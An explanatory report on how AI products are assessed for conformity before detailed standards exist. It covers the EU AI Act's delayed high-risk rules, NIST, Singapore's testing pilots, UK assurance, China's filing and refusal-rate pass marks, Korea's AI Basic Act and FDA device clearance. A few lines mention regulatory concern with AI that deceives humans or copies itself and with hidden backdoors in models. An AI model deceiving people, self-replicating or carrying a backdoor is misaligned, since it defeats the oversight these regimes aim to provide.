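# Conformity assessment of AI products before binding standards

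## What conformity assessment is, and how AI came to be sold before its standards

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Before an electric kettle goes on sale, for example, its maker has usually checked the wiring, a laboratory may have repeated the checks, and an authority may have checked that the laboratory is competent. Conformity assessment lets buyers trust a kettle without testing it themselves, and lets governments regulate millions of products that their own inspectors will never see.

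Conformity assessment developed for manufactured goods for which engineers had already written detailed standards. But companies were selling AI products such as chatbots and credit-scoring software while the technical standards for them were missing or half-written, and in some cases before any law on them existed. The European Union adopted a broad law on AI products, the AI Act, in 2024. In July 2026 it postponed the law's main product requirements, largely because the standards were late.

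### Who assesses, and what they do

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two organisations that publish international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. An assessor can therefore work from a sentence in a law instead of a detailed standard, although two assessors may read that sentence differently.

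Assessments also differ by who carries them out. If a bicycle helmet manufacturer drops its own helmets onto an anvil and records the damage, that is a first-party assessment. It is still first-party if the manufacturer hires a consultant to run the test, because the consultant works under the manufacturer's control. A cycle-hire firm that tries out samples before buying helmets carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties because they act for consumers and the public. A third party, such as a commercial test laboratory, is independent of the manufacturer and has no user's interest in the product.

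*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives everyday American examples that help distinguish four easily confused activities.

- **Testing** determines one or more characteristics of a product by a set procedure. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratories to test children's products. A test report gives results, and somebody else may have to decide whether they are good enough.
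- **Inspection** is an examination that often leans on professional judgement. The US Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry to see whether they meet labelling and packaging rules. The finding generally holds only for the items inspected, or for the batch from which they came.
- **Certification** is a third party's written statement that a product, system or person meets the requirements. The ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator rests on one.
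- **Accreditation** concerns the assessor. An authoritative body confirms that a toy-testing laboratory, for instance, is competent to run particular tests. Nobody learns from this whether any given toy is safe.

A statement of conformity issued by the product's maker is called a declaration. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration is generally used when a faulty product would do little harm, when the law punishes sellers of faulty products, or when someone can get such products off the market. These conditions are relevant to AI because the AI Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves. (A provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A high-risk system is one in a class to which the Act applies its full product requirements.) Even a third party's certificate conveys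 assurance but gives the buyer no legal guarantee on its own.

### The European model since 1985

On 7 May 1985 the Council (1985), which represents the governments of the member states, adopted a resolution on a "new approach" to technical rules. The Council said that technical barriers to trade between member states were leaving businesses uncertain about what they could sell where. According to *The 'New Approach'* by CEN, one of the European standards bodies, legislators would set only essential requirements, which are legal requirements that state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical means open. Standards bodies would supply the detail.

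Rules for a water pipe can be written at three levels of detail. A law might require only that the pipe be safe at the pressures it will meet in use. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a performance standard sets the pressure per unit area that the pipe must withstand and a test to check it, and the manufacturer may choose any material that passes. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it performs. The AI Act's essential requirements are written at the first, most general level. One of them requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a number.

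The EU overhauled the model in 2008 under the name New Legislative Framework. Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act* that one of the framework's two founding texts is a set of model provisions that legislators apply to each product law. These provisions cover assessment procedures and the bodies that carry them out. The other text governs accreditation. KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, points out in its notice *Blue Guide updated* that the older New Approach laws now come under the same framework. The AI Act follows the same pattern.

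The presumption of conformity links law and standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover, and committees of experts draft the standards. A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities now have to disprove conformity.

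A manufacturer may ignore the standard and show by other means that the product meets the law, but it then has to make the case itself. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so each harmonised standard for the AI Act will include an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the cord gives no assurance about the heating element.

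The model depends on standards being ready on time, and they are often late. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of the system that aimed to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC for the high-risk AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. That gave them 23 months, compared with the six-year average, in a field where practice is far less settled than it is for kettles or pipes. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

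Some EU laws, including the AI Act, allow the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, where suitable harmonised standards are lacking. Ashton reports that industry groups attacked a plan to extend this power to more product laws because they want industry to keep control of standard-setting and found the procedure unclear. The political deal of June 2026 on that plan lets the Commission act without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months.

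A deeper disagreement is about who should settle questions of value. A committee of engineers can reasonably decide how much pressure a pipe should bear, but how much a hiring tool's error rates may differ between ethnic groups is a question of value, and the AI Act's requirements protect fundamental rights as well as safety. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants to replace harmonised standards with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission, with legal experts who could assess standards against fundamental rights. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants an early check on draft laws and standards requests, partly to stop legislators from handing political issues to technical committees. Both groups see a risk in leaving such issues to technical committees, though they disagree about nearly everything else in the reform.

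### Three ways of being early

"Before binding standards" can describe three different legal positions, and a company's duties vary a good deal between them.

Sometimes AI products are sold before any law sets requirements for them. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year and a half before the EU published the AI Act. Even the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Council and the Parliament added one later. Data-protection and consumer law already applied to ChatGPT, but the EU had no AI product requirements to assess it against. A company in this position can still test its product and publish the results, but it chooses the criteria itself.

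Sometimes a law applies before the standards for it exist. This has been the case for models like the one behind ChatGPT since 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's chapter on them took effect. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for these models. The Commission refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity. Providers must still work out how to meet their legal duties, without the protection that a cited standard would give.

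Sometimes legislators have passed the law but postponed its application. A firm that sells software for scoring loan applicants is in this position in December 2026. It can read the requirements for high-risk systems in full, but no authority can enforce them against it yet. If it assesses its software now, it does so by choice, perhaps because a bank insists on it or because the firm would rather find problems early. It also lacks a full set of standards to work from, which is why the EU postponed the requirements.

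### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Under the original AI Act, the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

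| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under existing EU product law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The rest of the Act largely kept its timetable. For example, its bans on certain practices, which had applied since February 2025, remained in effect.

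The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the extension. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that each member state had to set up. They concluded that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs by more than keeping the original date was worth. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, also lists problems with technical standards as one cause of the extension.

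The case for the delay is strongest where a product needs an outside assessor. Only bodies that a member state has designated under the Act may carry out those assessments, and a state without a working authority cannot designate any. Under the old dates, some providers might have been required to have a certificate that nobody could issue. For providers who assess themselves, the argument is more about money and consistency. They would have had to interpret words like "appropriate" on their own, build their documents and tests around that interpretation, and possibly redo the work once the standards came out. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same words differently, a risk that the legislators mention.

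According to the legislators, the high-risk requirements complement existing product law by addressing risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. The case against the delay is that people will deal with systems that carry these risks for another year or more without the intended protection. Stand-alone systems, which have no product-safety law of their own, got the longer extension. A critic could add that harmonised standards were always optional. The requirements have been public since 2024, and a provider that assesses itself could have started from them, at some cost and with some uncertainty.

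The 16-month delay could permanently exempt products first sold during it, because the high-risk rules will cover a system sold before they apply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council also made clear that once a provider has lawfully sold a single copy, further copies of the same type and model may go on sale with no new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. But a credit-scoring tool that a private lender first buys in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2035 without ever having met the requirements.

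The exemption's importance depends on how often AI products change. Most software changes within eight years, and a significant redesign triggers the full requirements, including conformity assessment. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to postpone a redesign that might make an old system safer. On balance, the delay looks easy to defend for products that needed an assessor who did not exist, but harder to defend for self-assessed systems, where sparing providers some duplicated work is a weak reason for the exemption.

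The new dates also don't depend on the standards being ready. By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The rules for stand-alone systems begin to apply a little over thirteen months after that, and the Commission has to review each standard before citing it.

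## How governments and international bodies handled AI products before detailed rules

AI products also went on sale in other countries before detailed rules existed, and governments required very different things of the companies selling them. In the United States, the main federal framework for AI risk is voluntary, so a company can sell a chatbot without following it. In China, the company must satisfy a regulator, which runs its own tests on the chatbot, before the public can use it. South Korea has a binding law but for now hardly enforces it. Singapore and the United Kingdom have focused on testing and the firms that do it.

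### Voluntary frameworks in the United States and Japan

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank using it to vet a loan-scoring model would put someone in charge of the model, work out whom it could harm, measure how often it goes wrong and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. But the framework does not set a maximum error rate, and NIST does not collect or check the bank's work. A vendor's claim to "follow the NIST framework" is hard to prove or disprove because the framework specifies few requirements.

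Since then NIST has worked more on measurement. On 7 August 2026 it announced a draft method in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and invited comments until 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft has four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates private standard-setting in the US. This makes sense for a hospital and a bank, whose tools fail in different ways, but is less helpful to a buyer comparing two vendors who each designed their own tests. Another NIST draft gives guidance on automated benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that evaluators run on language models, according to ExecutiveGov.

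A voluntary framework can also change with the government's priorities. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists an upcoming revision of the Risk Management Framework that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and equity. A company that had cited the framework as its reason for testing a product for bias would then have to justify the testing another way.

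NIST also tests models itself, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and later GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during federal procurement. For an ordinary vendor, the procurement work may matter more than the framework, because a government buyer can reject a product. Except under some state laws on the most capable models, a poor result has no other direct consequence.

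Two Japanese ministries published the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, with separate advice for companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their own business. The guidelines come with checklists that companies fill in themselves. A completed checklist might help a software firm answer a customer's questions, but it is still a first-party assessment.

### Singapore's tests of working applications

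Singapore's government released AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, in 2022. A company uses the toolkit to test its model for properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its internal processes, and receives a report. The toolkit has no pass mark, and the company decides who sees the report.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired organisations that were already running generative AI applications with outside specialist testing firms. The 17 deployers and 16 testers came from Singapore and eight other places.

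The pilot tested whole applications because most existing work on AI testing concerned the safety of the underlying models. An application connects a model to a company's own data, processes and systems, and each connection can fail. A bank's chatbot could run on a thoroughly tested model and still quote last year's interest rate because its database contained an old document. The acceptable level of error also depends on the use. For example, according to the AI Verify Foundation, people tolerate fewer mistakes from a clinical application than from a customer service chatbot.

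The main difficulty was that the testing depended on human experts. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot's organisers found them essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. A laboratory can test a thousand kettles by one written procedure, but if every AI application needs experts to design the tests and interpret the results, assessment will be expensive, and two competent firms may reach different verdicts on the same product.

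After the pilot, Singapore consulted on a "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. The kit covers four risks: hallucination (false statements that the model presents as fact), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation, *What's next?*). The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and continues to match companies with testers. One of the sandbox's aims is to inform future testing standards (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026).

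An application that does badly in these programmes faces no penalty, and its owner decides what to fix. That probably makes companies more willing to have their applications tested. But the 17 deployers all volunteered, so their results can't show how often applications on the wider market fail.

### Britain's market for AI assurance

The British government wants private firms to check AI products. This work, usually called "assurance" in Britain, includes audits, tests and certification. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, argues that Britain already has a larger AI assurance market, relative to its economy, than the US, Germany or France. It also says that assurance firms have trouble finding skilled people and keeping up with AI development.

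Buyers of assurance also need a way to tell good assessors from bad ones. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that the government has outlined three models for this. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by wildandempty, summarises them as recognised credentials for people, certification of assurance methods and accreditation of firms. A consultant auditing a recruitment tool, for example, might hold a professional qualification, use a certified audit method or work for an accredited firm. Any of these would give her client more reason to trust the audit, but the client would still have to read it to find out whether the tool works. Wildandempty's commentary also notes that the government's roadmap does not discuss product regulation.

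By June 2026 a consortium was dividing up the UK's work on AI assurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards for assessors, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI.

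Without a legal duty, demand for assessment has to come from customers and investors. According to techUK, investors now require assurance evidence before they invest, insurers take it into account, and purchasing teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in this market growing, but the mechanism is plausible. Its weakness is that it protects only people with bargaining power. A large bank can insist on an audit of the software it buys, but a loan applicant rejected by that software has no contract with its maker.

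*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British public register of algorithms with China's filing system. Since February 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting it. Nobody reviews the record before it is published, and a department that fails to publish one can still use the tool. But anyone can read the records, and campaigners have used them to investigate how the government uses algorithms.

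### China's compulsory filing

China made filing compulsory for generative AI services before it had a national standard for testing them. Seven national authorities jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to internal research. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file if its service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". The rules define neither phrase, but Pi and colleagues found that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones.

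In China, the provider of a generative AI product must make two filings, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. It files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the generative service with the CAC's provincial office. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise, gives the best account of how this works in practice. It draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described the algorithm filing as largely a formality, but the filing for the generative service was much harder.

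For that second filing, the company submits its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own security assessment. It also gives officials accounts to try the product before launch. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, but it can repeat this process for a long time. The CAC has not published what its officials test, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected political and other content control to be the first priority.

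Scholars have disagreed about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The evidence favours Sheehan for public chatbots, because officials get access before launch and can prevent it. Pi and colleagues also classify the system as pre-market approval.

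The system has grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, and the total had reached 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter registration with local offices, which is open to products that call on a model already on file. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Beijing officials put the average filing time in the city at two months. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

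A company that skips filing may have to withdraw its product or pay a fine, and in extreme cases the people responsible may face criminal charges. Some app stores ask for a registration number before they list an app. Enforcement also covers much more than filing. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

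### The Chinese security assessment, step by step

Unlike most of the instruments in this section, the company's own assessment has numerical pass marks. They first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. Most of them remain in the current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

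Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including pornography and incitement to subvert the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A piece of training data or an answer "qualifies" if it contains none of these risks.

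The company must first build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It must update the keywords at least once a week, and the 2,000-question bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month. The company then runs the following checks, given here in the national standard's version.

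| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% qualify |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% qualify |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% qualify |
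| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% qualify |
| Refusal of questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refusals |
| Refusal of questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refusals |

The last check stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all sensitive questions. The chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and age.

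In the 2024 document, the company then marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". It may depart from a provision if it can prove that another measure achieves the same safety effect, much as a European manufacturer may depart from a harmonised standard. The overall conclusion is that the product meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all. "Partially" covers anything from a product that misses one provision to one that misses nearly all of them. If the company did the assessment itself, at least three people normally sign the report: its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part. The signatures matter because individuals can face charges in this system.

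These numbers are only rough measures. A model can pass the test of its answers even if 100 of 1,000 answers contain one of the listed risks, and neither document explains why 90% is enough. Each company also writes its own questions, so one company's 92% may reflect a harder test than another's 97%. Chance also affects the results, since a chatbot that would refuse only 93% of the questions it should refuse will still reach 95% on a random draw of 300 about one time in ten.

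The tests are also fairly easy. According to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, they consist of simple questions and answers, and companies do not have to try to trick the model into misbehaving. Companies may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders said that almost none did. Companies must also monitor what users type and what the model produces after launch, which partly makes up for these weaknesses. Provincial officials often expect more than the written minimum, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

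A company can also mislead the regulator about its training data. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on the origin of data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that firms could use forbidden data and conceal it. Officials can use a test account to check a chatbot's answers, but not the data it was trained on. Pi and colleagues likewise doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

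### How the technical document became a national standard

The cybersecurity committee circulated draft requirements in October 2023 and released the technical document on 29 February 2024, just over six months after the Interim Measures took effect. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The government issued the final version on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. This was much faster than the work on the EU's high-risk standards, but the Chinese committee had an easier task because it wrote mainly about the content of one kind of product, while the European standards have to cover both credit scoring and medical devices.

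Large technology companies helped write the Chinese rules, as they do in Europe. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business worked on both versions, and DeepSeek joined for the national standard.

The national standard dropped two passages from the 2024 document. One instructed providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. The other required a company that built on another firm's model to choose one already on file with the regulator. The standard has more on personal information in training data, hidden "backdoors" in models and models that run on a phone.

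The standard's main text sets the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The 96% and 98% marks for training data and both refusal rates appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference". The whole standard is "recommended" and not binding on its own, but Pi and colleagues found that in practice it works as the benchmark for filing. A company could argue that it doesn't have to meet the 95% refusal rate, but it would have to make that argument to the officials who decide when it can launch.

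### South Korea's framework law

South Korea passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024 and left much of the detail to a government decree. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with the decree and several sets of lower rules, as Yoo (2026) reported the day before. Companies had little time to study them because the Ministry of Science and ICT was still taking comments on the draft decree until 22 December 2025, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*.

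Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks in the Act. Providers of generative AI have transparency duties, developers of the most powerful models have safety duties, and high-impact AI has its own requirements. "High-impact" covers uses such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening, where a mistake can seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights. A single system can be both very powerful and high-impact, and must then meet both sets of requirements, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

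A firm that sells loan-screening software must first decide whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. If the product is high-impact, the firm needs a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the software's results as far as is technically possible, measures to protect users, and human supervision. It must also keep documents showing that it has done all this. The firm should also try to assess the product's effect on fundamental rights in advance. According to Chambers' *Korea releases draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the assessment under the draft decree identifies the people whose rights the product may affect, the rights concerned, and the likely social and economic consequences. The draft decree has no equivalent of China's pass marks.

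Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the firm does not need an outside certificate before it sells the software, but the ministry can investigate afterwards and order corrections. Fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company can be fined if it fails to appoint a required domestic representative, disobeys a corrective order or refuses an inspection. Chambers also lists failure to notify users. The firm would therefore be fined for a weak risk plan only if the ministry found the problem and ordered changes, and the firm refused to make them.

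The ministry is deferring both investigations and these fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US agency that advises exporters. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry has also opened a help desk and issued guidelines on several topics, including how to tell whether a system is high-impact.

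IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes this arrangement, arguing that the decree both delays the law's consequences and narrows its reach. It quotes the ministry's description of the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry can reply that companies did not see the final rules until they took effect, and that a year of advice may teach them more than a year of small fines. That is a reasonable case for a short delay, but the ministry has promised "at least" a year and set no end date.

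Korea has postponed only the enforcement of its high-risk duties, whereas the EU postponed the duties themselves. A Korean bank can therefore already ask its software supplier for the risk plan that Korean law requires.

### Company reports and joint government tests

The G7 countries drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code's 11 actions into a questionnaire and opened it on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that companies answer questions about how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes their answers. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a company is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

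The first round produced 25 reports. More than a year later, on 4 May 2026, the number of organisations with a published report was still 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the research and advocacy group CAIDP. On 28 May, the OECD launched a shorter version designed for small and medium-sized firms and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. OECD (2026) describes the changes. Pledges are easy to make, so the number of finished reports will be a better measure.

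Readers have had trouble using the reports. A commentary from the Mexican university UDLAP recommends more structured guidance, so that the answers can be compared, and more openness about auditing, to separate what companies do from what they intend. A company might report that outside experts attack its models before release but leave out how many experts there were, how long they had and what they found. Publication still has some value, because a false statement is on record under the company's name and a journalist or former employee can contradict it.

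Government AI institutes have also tested models together. In February 2025, Singapore and Japan released a joint testing report under the international network of AI safety institutes (MDDI, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*). The project examined whether the safeguards of language models hold up in languages other than English. The British and American institutes have also worked together. Such exercises check the institutes' methods, for example whether testers in two countries count the same answer as harmful, and do not pass or fail products. Standards bodies need such agreement before they can write a pass mark that means the same thing in different countries.

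### What each approach lets others verify

| Instrument | What the company hands over | Who checks | Yardstick | If the product falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Japanese frameworks | Nothing | The company | Its own targets | No legal penalty |
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | A working application | A testing firm | Tests designed for that application | The company decides what to fix |
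| UK assurance market | Whatever the client requires | A private assessor | Set by contract | The client may walk away |
| China's filing | Assessment report, keywords, test questions and test accounts | The company, then officials | National standard and officials' own tests | No launch until it improves |
| South Korea's Act | Documents, if the ministry investigates | The ministry | Act, decree and guidelines | Corrective order, then a small fine |
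| G7 and OECD reports | Answers to a questionnaire | Any reader | Code of conduct | Bad publicity |
| Joint government tests | Often nothing, if the model is public | Government institutes | Shared test methods | No legal penalty |

The most useful evidence in this table for a buyer comes from Singapore, because it concerns the application people will actually use, but the buyer sees it only if the deployer agrees. British accreditation would help the buyer decide whether to trust the tester. Korean law should produce documents that an inspector could use to reconstruct what a company knew before an accident, but nobody will know how good those documents are until the ministry starts inspecting.

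China is the only country here that both tests general AI products and can hold them back before launch, but it publishes almost none of the evidence. Pi and colleagues found that the public gets little more than each product's name, provider, category, purpose and number, in Word files that readers have to download one batch at a time. In Britain, anyone can read departments' detailed entries in the register of government algorithms, but no regulator has checked them.

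The Chinese results also provide little evidence about risks outside the list. A high score shows that a chatbot mostly avoids forbidden content when answering questions its maker wrote, but not that it gives sound medical advice or resists a determined attacker. Other governments could use the same test format, including its minimum samples and its check against excessive refusal, to test for different risks. They would still need to decide who writes the questions, and they should not choose the company being tested.

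## Approving AI in medical devices and vehicles under existing product law

Some AI products needed a regulator's approval long before anyone passed a law on AI, because they were types of product that regulators already controlled. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram is a medical device, and a driverless shuttle bus is a motor vehicle. Device and vehicle regulators can usually keep such products off the market, a power that few authorities outside China have over general AI products. But device and vehicle regulators also had no AI standards to judge by. Device regulators in the United States mostly compared new products with older ones. Vehicle regulators had no older driverless bus to compare with, so they began asking manufacturers to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle was safe.

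### Three American routes for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed AI-enabled devices onto the market through the same three routes as other devices: 510(k) clearance, a De Novo request and premarket approval.

Most companies use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. Suppose a company has written software that flags possible brain bleeds on hospital scans. It names a similar product already legally on sale, called the predicate, and tries to show that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, but the technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the company shows with data that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company normally doesn't have to show that patients recover better when a hospital uses the software.

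If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. When the FDA grants one, it creates a new class of device and sets conditions for it, such as the performance tests a manufacturer must run. Later products can use the first product as their predicate. In this way the FDA has produced something like AI standards for one type of product at a time.

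Premarket approval is for the devices that could do the most harm. The company must prove, usually with clinical studies, that its device is safe and effective in its own right.

On 5 September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries. *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, a tabulation by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, shows that 1,553 of them (96.2%) were authorized through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The list is incomplete, as the FDA warns, because it includes only devices whose public summaries mention AI.

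The share of AI devices cleared through 510(k), by comparison with an existing device, has hardly changed. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study that found 1,376 of 1,430 devices had used 510(k) by the end of 2025. An earlier study, covered by the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2025), counted 877 of 903 by August 2024. About three-quarters of the 903 were for radiology, probably because hospital scans are already digital and researchers can check the software against a radiologist's reading.

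### The clinical evidence and the recalls

Few of these devices have been through a clinical trial. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) summarises a study of 691 of them, which found reported data from a randomised trial for only six and reported patient outcomes for under 1%.

A randomised trial would be excessive for software that sharpens an image or measures a heart chamber, since stored scans with known answers can show how well it works. The low figures are more worrying for software that changes what doctors do. Stored scans can't show whether a tool that finds more small spots on the lungs would save lives or lead to biopsies for healthy people.

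Comparison shows that a new device is about as good as an older one, but the older one may have reached the market the same way. The chain of comparisons can run back through several products before it reaches a clinical study, if it ever does. The comparison holds only for the version the company submitted, although the FDA can agree in advance to a plan for specified later changes.

In the same study, manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of the devices, or about 40. Without a figure for similar devices that contain no AI, it is hard to tell whether this rate is high. Some recalls may have been unrelated to the model, and the newest devices had been out too briefly for many faults to appear. Still, each recall shows that someone found a fault and had to act on it.

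The method works best for software with one narrow job. A chatbot that answers any clinical question has no obvious predicate, and no single set of scans could test it. American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued for a separate law on AI models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

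### Where EU device law and the AI Act overlap

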